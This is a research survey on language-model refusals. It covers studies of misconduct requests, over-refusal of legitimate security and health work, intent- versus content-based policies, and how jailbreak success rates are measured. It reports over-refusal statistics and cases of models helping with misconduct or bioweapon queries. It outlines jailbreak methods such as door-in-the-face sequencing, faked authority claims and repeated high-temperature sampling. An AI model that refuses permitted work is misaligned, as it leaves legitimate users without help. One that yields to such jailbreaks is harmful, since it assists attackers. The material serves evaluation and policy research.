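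All of these experiments needed access to a network's internals, and the models whose sizes the papers give have between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The evidence for commercial models is only behavioural. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) provides the best of it, and reports tests of eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 270 research scenarios. Each scenario had four versions that asked for help with misconduct, some more openly than others, and a fifth that was legitimate. The researchers asked a model in one conversation whether fulfilling the request would be misconduct, and sent it the request itself in another.

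The models identified 91% of the most covert versions as misconduct but refused only about a third. Of all the misconduct requests they identified as such, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% and GPT-4o with 72.5%. The models also labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct, so asking them about misconduct may have made them more likely to apply that label. The models classified and answered the requests in separate conversations, so it is unknown whether they made the same assessment while answering.

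Meguimtsop and Acuna also used a system prompt to tell the models to assess each request before responding. The refusal rate rose from 58% to 87% for misconduct requests and from 2% to 6% for legitimate ones. The models could evidently make this assessment, but it often affected their replies only when they were prompted to make it. Even with the system prompt, some models failed to refuse many of the most covert requests. Llama 4 Maverick's refusal rate for these rose from 5.6% to 31.1%.

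### A changed decision, task or answer

If rewording a request lowers the refusal rate by thirty percentage points, the model may be attempting a task it used to refuse, or the new request may be for a different task that it would have done all along. For example, a model that refuses to write a letter impersonating a bank may still explain how such letters deceive people. Getting that explanation doesn't show that the model has become more willing to write the letter.

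Rewording can affect both the model's decision to answer and the quality of the answer. The first changes s, the chance that the model attempts a substantive answer, and the second changes k, the chance that an attempt is correct. If the rewording changes the task itself, the old and new values of s belong to different requests, and comparing them is little help in understanding either request.

To test how wording affects a model's decision to answer, an experimenter has to vary the wording while keeping fixed what a fully cooperative answer would provide. Testing its effect on the quality of the answer requires questions with known answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) rewords benchmark questions without changing their meaning or the order of the answer options, so any change in score should come from the wording. Studies of refusal seldom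 check quality in this way, so most of their figures show only whether a model answered.

### Security terms and claims of authority

Cybersecurity is a good field for testing whether individual words trigger refusals, because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so every refusal withheld help from a legitimate user. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

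The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained at least one of eleven security terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which the user signalled authority, for instance by mentioning the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of those without such a signal. They refused 50% of prompts that had both a security term and a signal of authority, but this figure is weak evidence because it rests on so few prompts. The published percentages imply that only about 118 prompts contained a security term and about ten of those also signalled authority, so 50% probably means five refusals out of ten.

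The prompts with and without security terms were different prompts that students happened to write, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as semantically equivalent. A student analyzing malware is more likely to mention a payload than one reading logs. The models refused 34.3% of malware-analysis prompts and none of the log-analysis ones, so the tasks may explain some of the difference that the study attributes to wording. Similarly, users may be more likely to mention their authority when they can see that a request looks bad.

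In the same study, a classifier trained to predict refusals from the security terms and claims of authority alone did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.572. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning reached 0.827, which also counts against a simple effect of words. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models respond to a prompt's overall resemblance to harmful requests, and that security terms increase that resemblance.

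The refusal counts are also too high. Software labelled the replies by searching for phrases that suggest a refusal. On 200 replies that people also labelled, the software counted 50% as refusals, while the people counted 35%. The phrases included warnings about possible misuse, which a model might well attach to a full answer about an exploit. If so, the software overcounted refusals more for prompts with security terms, and the true gap between the groups is smaller than reported.

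For claims of authority, the team also ran something closer to an experiment, in which a model rewrote prompts to remove the claim but keep the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But the team describes the prompts chosen for rewriting as the ones the models had refused. Larsen's repeated trials showed that a model that refuses once may answer the same prompt on the next try, so part of the fall could have happened without rewriting. In the example the team prints, the rewrite also changed the stated purpose.

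*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by adding a claim of legal authority before an otherwise identical request. The small, locally run models refused more often with the claim than without it. The researchers then reworded two of the claims, one to be a lawyer and one to act for a supreme court, and repeated the test on 200 English requests about sexual matters, the category with the most refusals. The claims still increased refusals, but the effect of the rewording varied by model. Llama refused 11 and 12 of the 200 requests under the two versions of the lawyer claim, while Apertus went from 34 to 57.

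The study infers from this that the claim itself makes refusals more likely, whatever its exact wording. But the rewordings matched the originals in length and style, so any formal preamble of that length might have the same effect. It is also unclear why a claim of authority would make a model more cautious. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which often include false claims of authority. Neither study can show whether a model should respond to an unverifiable claim at all, because that is a question of policy.

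### Requests to act, to judge and to explain

Meguimtsop and Acuna found that models refused requests asking whether an action was acceptable about 33 percentage points more often than requests to carry it out, even after allowing for how openly the request described the misconduct. To test whether the form of the request caused this difference, they asked Claude Fable 5.1 to rewrite 200 misconduct requests, changing one feature of each. Fable 5.1 declined to rewrite 40, and another 44 rewrites failed a check that the intended feature had changed and the other important ones hadn't. The researchers sent the remaining 116 pairs of original and rewritten requests to all eight models.

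| Change to the request | Pairs | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the act is acceptable, instead of asking for it | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| States the facts that the output would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| States what the requester stands to gain | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Gives improving the document as the goal, instead of misleading others | 13 | 44% | 41% |

The rise from 52% to 88% comes from 32 requests, each sent to eight models. The published 95% confidence interval for the increase, 29.7 to 42.2 points, is about the width expected from 256 independent comparisons. Eight responses to the same request are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The small fall in the last row could easily be due to chance.

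The obvious explanation for a change of that size is that the task changed. A model asked to write a methods section that leaves out an awkward fact has to produce a misleading text, while a model asked whether the omission is acceptable only has to give a verdict. Replying that the omission would mislead readers fully answers the second request, but the study's judges, who checked whether a response refused or gave meaningful help with misconduct, would presumably have counted that reply as a refusal. Much of the rise may then come from models correctly answering an easier question. Stating the hidden facts keeps the task nearly the same, so the 16-point increase in the second row is better evidence of a changed decision. That increase is still not an effect of wording alone, because the model has received new information.

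In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) deliberately changed the task in requests that a model had refused on some tries and answered on others. The original requests asked for usable content such as instructions, code or text to send. A model rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead. The target models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. Judging by the original requests' refusal rates, they would have answered about 29 of the 265 on all four tries by chance if the rewriting had made no difference.

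Moving away from a request to act raised refusals in the misconduct study and removed them in Jordan's study. Both results make sense if models nearly always answer questions that ask only for a judgement or an explanation. The misconduct study counted the usual answer, that the act is unacceptable, as a refusal, while Jordan's study counted an explanation as compliance. Neither result shows that the models became more or less willing to fulfil the original requests, and a red team that scored the 263 explanations as successful jailbreaks would have learned nothing about the safeguard on those requests.

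### Personas and answer formats

Assigning a model a role is another common way of varying a prompt. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The prompt asked how a person of that description, rather than the user or the model, would label a piece of text. The labelling tasks were all permitted, so every refusal was an over-refusal.

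The team tested 16 open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. They combined three phrasings with three answer formats to get nine versions of each prompt. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they tested each text with ten random combinations of persona and prompt version, which gave roughly 127,000 prompts per model.

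The choice of model affected refusals most. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts, while Qwen 2.5 32B refused none. The task came next, with average refusal rates of 1.4% for the logical task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. Persona mattered less, and the version of the prompt mattered least. The personas with the highest average refusal rates were a Black person (14.7%) and a White person (12.3%), and an able-bodied person had the lowest (4.2%). Adding a persona raised Qwen 1.5 32B's refusal rate on the offensiveness task from zero to 17.3%, but Llama 2 13B refused about three quarters of those prompts even without one.

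Averaging hides a large effect of answer format. Ten of the sixteen models refused fewer than 4% of the offensiveness prompts, so changing the prompt could have made little difference to them. But Qwen 1.5 32B refused 52% of the prompts that allowed a free-form answer, which made up about a third of the total. Its overall refusal rate was 17.3%, so it must have refused almost none of the prompts that allowed only a label. The figures for Gemma 2 9B imply the same pattern.

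Requiring a bare label leaves no room for an explanation, caveat or objection, so it changes the task as well as the format. It may also produce labels of little use. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted refusals but did not report whether the labels were correct. They also counted any reply that began with "no" and a comma or full stop as a refusal, although some of the free-form prompts ask whether a person would classify a text in a certain way, and "no" could begin a genuine answer.

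These are older models, and the newer Llama and Qwen versions in the study refused far less than their predecessors, while Gemma's second generation refused more than its first. The results are therefore a poor guide to how personas affect the commercial models of 2026. They are better evidence that a study of one model, with one task and one answer format, can reach almost any conclusion about personas.

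### Earlier turns in the conversation

Earlier turns of a conversation are also part of the prompt. People are more likely to grant a request if they have just refused a larger one, and social psychologists call the technique of asking in this order "door in the face". Jordan tested whether it also works on nine commercial language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The main test used 60 small requests, each asking for a negative opinion about some class of real institutions. Each had a larger version that demanded much more of the same kind. Jordan sent each small request under four conditions: alone, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, after the model had refused the larger version, and after it had refused an unrelated large request. Jordan ran each combination ten times per model and counted a request as answered only if two judge models from other companies agreed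 that it was. The small request was worded the same way each time and asked for the same output, so differences between the columns below reflect changes in the models' decisions about whether to answer.

| Model | Small request alone | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
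| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the smaller request about equally often when it came alone. After refusing the larger request, Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller one more than twice as often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped answering it. Neither a model's size nor its release date explains the difference. The results for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are consistent with no effect.

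The harmless question lowered the rate in every model, by 17.8 points on average, so a comparison with the middle column would have made the technique seem to work on several models where it had no effect or backfired. The unrelated refusal separates the effect of the concession from the effect of having just refused something. In all nine models, refusing the larger version of the same request led to more answers than refusing something unrelated, so the concession itself helps. The effect of having just refused something varies by model, from a rise of 16.8 points in Opus 5 to a fall of 30.5 points in Haiku 4.5.

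None of this extended to the refusals that safety evaluators usually study. Jordan repeated the test with six models on public benchmark requests that they had sometimes refused, and no model answered significantly more often after refusing a larger version. Opus 5's answer rate fell by 13.3 points. About 92% of the benchmark refusals that two classifying models agreed on were responses to operational requests, meaning requests for something a person could use. Jordan tentatively suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with the refusal it has just given. A model that has refused to rank institutions can still offer one hedged opinion without contradicting itself, but writing a shorter set of instructions would contradict a refusal to write instructions.

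That explanation is based only on the models' behaviour. The main results also cover only one family of requests, which Jordan chose because Opus 5 sometimes refused them, and the models as their companies were running them in August 2026.

### What paired prompts could settle

It is still unclear whether a claim of authority raises refusals because of what it claims or because any preamble would. It is also unclear whether a change of wording acts on the harmfulness signal or only on the refusal signal, and how much of a rewrite's effect remains when the requested output stays the same. One experiment with matched prompts could address all three questions.

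It would begin with several hundred dual-use questions that the policy permits and that have known answers, so that every refusal is an over-refusal and evaluators can score every answer for accuracy. Each question would appear in several paraphrases. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) has already built about 10,000 prompts along these lines, by generating close variants of 2,000 requests from existing tests of over-refusal. The experimenter would then put a claim of authority in front of each paraphrase, and separately a neutral statement of the same length and formality. If rᵢ is the refusal rate for question i, averaged over its paraphrases and over repeated tries in fresh conversations, then

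effect of the claim = mean over i of [rᵢ(with the claim) − rᵢ(with the neutral statement)]

If the result is near zero, the preamble probably caused the extra refusals in the legal study, but if it is clearly positive, the claim matters. Comparing the effect with the variation between paraphrases of the same question would show whether it is large relative to the effect of ordinary rewording. Jordan found that most of the variation in effects was between requests, so an experimenter with a limited budget should add questions before repeats.

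In open-weight models, the experimenter could record the harmfulness and refusal signals together. If a claim raises both, that would suggest the network represents the request as more dangerous. If it raises only the refusal signal, safety training has more likely tied refusal to the usual wording of such claims.

The remaining part would repeat Jordan's rewriting test and add a control that Jordan says was missing. The models would receive each rewrite that asks for an explanation, along with a paraphrase that still asks for the original deliverable. If they refuse the paraphrases about as often as the originals, the change of task accounts for the 263 answers. If they also answer many of the paraphrases, the original refusals depended partly on wording, and a test using only the original wording would have overstated how reliably the models withhold the content.

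## Should a stated role or purpose change the answer?

A model usually can't check a user's claim, such as "I'm a nurse" or "this is for a security audit." Ignoring a true claim may deny help to someone the policy is meant to serve, and believing a false one lets an attacker get restricted help by typing one sentence. An intent-based policy lets the stated role or purpose affect the decision, while a content-based policy goes by what the answer would contain. Campbell and colleagues found that some models refuse more often when a user claims authority, but that doesn't settle which policy developers should choose.

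### What an unverifiable claim is worth

A claim is useful evidence only if legitimate users make it more often than attackers do. By Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability,

odds of an attacker after the claim = odds before × P(claim | attacker) / P(claim | legitimate user)

Suppose a request comes from one attacker for every 1,000 legitimate users. If half the legitimate users mention their profession and only a tenth of attackers invent one, there is one attacker for every 5,000 legitimate users among people who make the claim. But the claim is easy to fake, so if it reliably gets better answers, attackers will learn to make it every time. The ratio then rises to one in every 500, and the claim is no longer evidence that a user is legitimate.

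Some users do hide what they are doing. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips) quotes the company as saying that the users tried to "obfuscate the purpose of their research". One of them, affiliated with a military research institute, asked for a draft grant application for work that would make a virus more transmissible. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026).

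Anthropic closed the accounts without establishing whether the researchers meant harm, because such work can also have legitimate scientific purposes. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* makes this point about the grant application. If a company with account records and months of activity can't determine intent, a model reading one prompt has little chance. The five cases don't show how often users lie, since they include only people Anthropic caught and chose to write about.

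### Deciding by content

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed content-based proposal in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, published in February and written mainly at the AI security company Irregular. They found that three leading models refused a request to collect credentials from a company's cloud storage and delete the activity logs when it had an openly malicious introduction, but complied when the introduction was different.

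They propose rating each request on five parameters:

| Parameter | What the rating measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the response demonstrates | Non-expert to expert with 10 or more years' experience |
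| Defensive benefit | How much the response could improve security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Extremely rare to extremely common |

Security experts developed the parameters by writing harmless, dual-use and malicious prompts and rating them while ignoring the stated intent. They then looked for pairs of prompts with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently. When they found such a pair, they added or redefined a parameter, and they continued until they found no more obvious counterexamples.

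Linder and colleagues estimate offensive value for each answer separately. Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the answer would raise an attacker's chance of success, and offensive risk indicates how much harm a successful attack would do. Since one answer could help with several attacks, the evaluator takes either the average or the worst case. The estimate of defensive value covers all users and combines the benefit of an answer with how often defenders need it. The method treats the two differently because a few capable attackers cause much of the harm, while the benefits accumulate over many ordinary users.

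The comparison leaves out how many attackers send each kind of request. An answer that might do serious harm in an attacker's hands has a much higher expected harm if one sender in ten is an attacker than if one in a million is. Linder and colleagues suggest later adding the frequency of illegitimate use. They also treat a low frequency of legitimate use as a weak sign of malicious intent, so they infer intent from the kind of request rather than from what the user says.

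The developer still has to choose where to draw the line, and three example policies show how much that choice matters. The strictest permits only requests with low offensive risk and enough defensive benefit. It would block a request for help hardening the settings of an organisation's domain name system, which directs traffic to its website and email. The request contributes nothing to an attack, but the experts rated its risk as medium, which is too high for this policy. Two more permissive policies, which use all five parameters, allow it. Linder and colleagues say the strict policy would block many legitimate requests, and they don't recommend any of the three.

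A model that ignores stated intent entirely also ignores users who say they are attacking someone. Attackers have every reason to claim a good purpose and none to admit a bad one, so an admission is much better evidence than a reassurance. A developer could let stated purposes count only against the user, so that the model refuses people who announce an attack but doesn't reward anyone for lying. This rule would catch few competent attackers, because they would leave the admission out, but it would do little harm to legitimate users.

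Content also matters when the user means well. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has worked with OpenAI to study how bioscience researchers can use AI systems safely, notes that a chatbot's help with a complex experiment could be dangerous whether a graduate student or a malicious actor asks for it. Even if the student told the truth about their purpose, a bad protocol would be no safer.

A project split into small requests is harder for a content-based policy to handle, because each request may contribute little to an attack while the series contributes a great deal. Linder and colleagues therefore call their framework necessary but not sufficient, and say developers also need to monitor activity across requests.

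### The hantavirus case

Content-based refusals also affect people whose work is legitimate and urgent. The best-known example comes from a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. According to Digital Trends' summary, Claude's restrictions "reportedly interfered with" researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* says Claude "blocked" the researchers. Both articles rely on the same investigation, so the second article's stronger wording is not independent confirmation.

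The outbreak was probably the one in spring 2026. In a letter to the US health secretary, Warnock (2026) dates its first death to 11 April and says that the World Health Organization received notice of it on 2 May. If so, it is unclear how the CDC researchers could use Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, had already told its employees to stop using it after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes the email). The researchers may have had another way to use Claude, the department may have restored access by then, or the investigation may have been into a different outbreak.

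One ordinary user reported something similar in an anonymous forum discussion, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, though this is weak evidence. The user says Claude answered questions about the virus, but a filter stopped the chat when they asked about developing a vaccine. A content-based filter could easily make this mistake because vaccine and weapons research can use the same methods.

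These accounts omit the details that would matter most to the dispute over stated roles: whether the CDC researchers told Claude who they were, whether the model or a separate classifier stopped them, and how much work they lost. If a classifier reacted to the subject, naming their employer might have made no difference. The case suggests that biology safeguards can hinder legitimate users at a bad time, but it doesn't show that believing their claims about who they were would have been a good remedy.

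The same investigation found that ChatGPT also answered requests it should have refused. Hundreds of users asked it about making poisons or biological weapons, and some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI executives told staff the company's models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers. The reports don't show which kind of error is more common at either company, because they don't give the total number of biology requests or the number of wrong refusals.

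### Giving a partial answer

A model can give a partial answer instead of answering in full or refusing. In 2025 OpenAI introduced "safe-completions" with GPT-5, an approach it described as output-centric safety training. This approach bases training on what an answer contains, instead of teaching the model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. The model can then help up to a safe level of detail. For example, if a user asks about two cleaning products that react to form a dangerous gas, the model could explain which products to keep apart and what to do after an exposure, but leave out how to produce more of the gas.

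The user's honesty matters less when an answer is safe for anyone to read. Linder and colleagues suggest adding partial answers to their framework, because these can reduce risk and still be of some use to the user. Models seem able to give such help on at least some subjects, since they answered nearly all of Jordan's rewritten requests for explanations.

A safe level of detail is hard to find. A partial answer can still contain too much, as in the replies where Claude Fable 5.1 declined a request but gave related practical detail. It can also leave out what an expert needs. A member of the public may need only the general explanation, but a vaccine researcher usually knows that already and needs the specific step that the model omits. For that researcher, a partial answer is little better than a refusal, but an evaluator who counts only refusals would record it as a success.

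### Checking identity outside the prompt

Under verified access, which companies often call trusted access, the company or a partner institution confirms who a user is instead of relying on the user's claim, and then gives their account looser safeguards. This evidence is much harder for an attacker to fake. If attackers can obtain a verified account only one hundredth as often as legitimate professionals can, verification lowers the odds of an attacker, as described above, by a factor of 100.

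OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users for access to advanced capabilities and monitor how accounts behave, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that OpenAI's programmes for approved researchers and organisations apply fewer automated restrictions. Anthropic takes the same approach with Mythos 5.1.

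Other customers may still get an answer, but from a less capable model. Leong says Fable 5 rejects dual-use biology requests entirely, while the Irish Times says Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8. Both can be true if Fable declines and Opus replies instead.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, wants companies to withhold more biological information and share it only with approved users. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), he tests chatbots, often by playing a version of himself, a scientist exploring virology. His claimed role is close to the truth, but an impostor could type the same words.

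Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from its five cases. It wrote that safe access to such material will require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy" and enough retained data to detect misuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested relying on pharmaceutical companies' existing protocols for handling dangerous material. The AI company would then not have to judge every scientist itself, but access would be only as secure as the pharmaceutical company's controls.

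Verifying who someone is does not establish what they will do. The user who asked for the grant application had a real institutional affiliation, and that affiliation made Anthropic more suspicious. In another case, requests came through a platform serving many life-science researchers, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions, so identifying the platform would not have identified the person asking. Anthropic says state actors of concern "routinely evade" its access controls, which in these cases included restrictions on where people could use its models.

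Independent researchers, students and staff at small organisations may also struggle to get approval, even for legitimate work. Linder and colleagues propose several levels of access, from basic registration to a full identity check like a bank's. A security volunteer could then get some extra help without the paperwork that a large laboratory can handle. For unverified users, the developer still has to decide how to respond based on the content of the request, the stated intent or both.

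### Looking at the system as well as the request

An AI agent can take actions such as opening websites and running software, so it can also inspect the system a user wants it to test. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that agents do this before deciding whether to help. Under this framework, an agent should always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, the power grid or transport, and always agree to work on obvious practice targets. For all other targets, the decision depends on context.

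They call it a false refusal when an agent declines to test a harmless practice system because it looks real, and false compliance when it attacks a real system because it looks harmless. They found both in experiments with eight models. Several models refused practice targets that seemed to be real websites, yet most models rarely refused when the setting was more realistic. The agents often relied on surface labels and seldom inspected a target before refusing, so even a correct refusal didn't usually show that the agent had understood the target.

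The experiments cover only websites, and the researchers ran every model in the same agent software, so other software might produce different results. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that agents can't reliably verify authorisation. An agent might learn from inspecting a website that it belongs to a hospital, but not whether the hospital hired the person asking for the test. For the always-refuse group, agents avoid this problem by refusing everyone, including authorised testers. The researchers leave the rules for the large middle group to future work.

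### One request under each policy

Suppose a developer at an online shop gives an agent the shop's code and asks, "Review this for common security flaws, then check which ones affect our live site." The developer may or may not mention their job. An intruder who has stolen the code could send the same request and claim to have the same job.

| Policy | Developer who explains their job | Developer who doesn't | Intruder who claims the job |
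|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-based | Full help | Possible refusal | Full help |
| Content-based | Code review, perhaps the live check | Same | Same |
| Safe completion | List of flaws and repairs, no live check | Same | Same |
| Verified access | Full help if verified, otherwise the public service | Same | Public service, unless they control a verified account |
| Environment-based | Depends on context, with no settled rule | Same | Same |

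Under the content-based policy, the code review is easy to decide. Linder and colleagues rate a very similar request as a minimal contribution to an attack, and an almost identical one as quite common among defenders. The decision on the live check depends on how experts rate it. Suppose they rate it as a meaningful contribution with medium risk and practitioner-level complexity. If they also rate its benefit as significant and the request as quite common, both of the more permissive example policies allow it. If they rate the benefit as moderate and the request as quite uncommon, only the most permissive policy does. Linder and colleagues describe the frequency ratings as highly subjective, so two careful teams could make opposite decisions about this developer.

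The safe completion gives the developer most of what they need, because they can repair the flaws without proving that each one affects the live site. It also shows the intruder where the flaws are. Verified access is the only policy in the table that can reliably distinguish between the two people, but it doesn't help a developer who isn't verified.

The environment-based result depends on the target. The agent can test an obvious practice copy on the developer's own computer if the developer asks. It should refuse a live check of a hospital's site, even if the hospital's own security staff ask for one. The shop's site is in the middle group, where the agent still has to consider the user's stated purpose.

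### Errors in both directions

A fair comparison needs two error rates for each policy. Let f be the share of legitimate requests that the policy refuses and c the share of malicious requests that it answers. If a company receives L legitimate and M malicious requests in a month, a useful answer is worth B on average and a harmful one costs H, then

monthly cost of errors = L · f · B + M · c · H

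In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 legitimate requests and ten malicious ones. A content-based policy refuses 12% of the legitimate requests and answers 10% of the malicious ones, while an intent-based policy refuses 4% and answers 60%. Switching to the intent-based policy gives legitimate users 800 more answers and attackers five more. This is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does less than 160 times as much harm as a useful answer does good, so neither error rate is enough by itself to choose a policy. Harm might stay below that threshold in routine web security, but it could be far above it in work on dangerous pathogens.

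Existing studies provide only parts of this calculation. Campbell and colleagues studied requests from defenders, so their data help estimate f but not c. Linder and colleagues measured neither rate for their example policies. Jones and colleagues looked for both kinds of error, but they chose the targets and tasks themselves, so their results don't show how often each situation arises in ordinary use.

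Verified-access programmes could provide better estimates of f. A company could run its public safeguards on verified users' requests without blocking any, and count how many they would have stopped. It would need to recruit people from small organisations too, since staff at large laboratories may ask different questions. Reviewers should also check whether a partial answer would have met the user's need. Otherwise, the count will be biased towards safe completions that leave out the useful part.

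To estimate c, a red team could pursue the same harmful goals under each policy, free to invent roles, split up requests and try to obtain verified accounts. The company should count completed goals rather than individual answers, because one harmful project may involve dozens of innocent-looking requests. It would also need to repeat the test some months after introducing a policy, because an intent-based policy might look good at first, while few attackers know which claims work, and get steadily worse as they find out.

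## What an attack success rate measures

A red team that pursues 200 forbidden goals and judges that it has achieved 60 of them reports an attack success rate of 30%. Readers usually want to infer something broader from that number, such as how safe the model is or how well a jailbreak works. Whether they can depends on which goals the team chose, what it counted as success and how many tries it allowed itself.

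### A rate as an estimate

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare a red-teaming study with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one survive for three years, doctors care because the two figures estimate how future patients will do. A trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be useless for this, however many patients it enrolled. The researchers argue that jailbreak studies often make this kind of comparison.

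An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of some underlying probability, which they call α. Its value depends on:

- the goals, meaning which forbidden requests matter and how often each one comes up;
- the success criterion, which says what a response must contain to count as a success;
- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get and how the system under test is set up.

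Changing any of these changes α, even if the model stays the same. Comparing two rates is therefore meaningful only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each test must also measure its own α accurately, which they call measurement validity. In practice, a test uses a list of prompts in place of the full range of goals and a judge in place of the ideal success criterion, and either can be a poor substitute.

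A team needs only one example to show that a model can be made to give a certain kind of answer. Problems arise when someone turns a collection of such examples into a success rate and uses it to rank models.

### Counting repeated attempts

The phrase "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but most studies report the share of goals that the attacker achieved, and they differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

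P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, the chance is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% for their own and 31% for an established method. Their method varied the model's sampling settings, generating eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 responses for the judge. For the established method, they generated one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a method with a 1% chance of success per response would score 98% with 392 responses per request and 1% with one, so the two published rates can't show which method is more effective.

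One experiment tested the effect of sampling settings by taking 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature. At high temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

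Applying the formula to a model's average success rate overstates what repetition alone can achieve whenever the success probability varies between requests. Suppose one model answers each of 100 forbidden requests 1% of the time, while another always answers one of them and never answers the other 99. Both have a 1% success rate for a single attempt. After 100 attempts on every request, the attacker will have achieved about 63 goals with the first model but only one with the second.

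Real attempts also affect one another. A person learns from a refusal and changes the next prompt, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. But the company may ban the account or block the approach. Jordan also found that an earlier refusal in the same conversation can make another refusal more or less likely.

The results of a recent public competition are hard to reconcile with the assumption that each attempt succeeds independently. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports that in a November 2026 contest 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of about 1,260 each, and that 2.8% of the messages produced a "break". If every message had the same 2.8% chance, someone who sent only 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break, yet only 1,179 people, or 26%, got any. Many entrants may have sent only a few messages, which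 would partly explain the low share. But those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that people who find a working approach keep using it. The break rate also varied by model, from 0.3% of attempts on the hardest to 11.4% on the easiest.

Because repeating a request can greatly raise its success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues want every new jailbreak to beat the simple baseline of sending the plain request many times. They tested this baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, with 160 requests that Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods. With 50 responses per request at a high temperature, 83% of the plain requests succeeded. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little.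 The result is strong evidence that many of the jailbreaks worked no better than repeating the plain request. It is weaker evidence that the model was unsafe, because of what some of the 160 requests contained.

### Requests that break no policy

Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories, intending them to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests on the first try without a jailbreak. In a few categories, the rate was 80% to 94%. Either the models had almost no safeguards in those areas or the requests weren't harmful.

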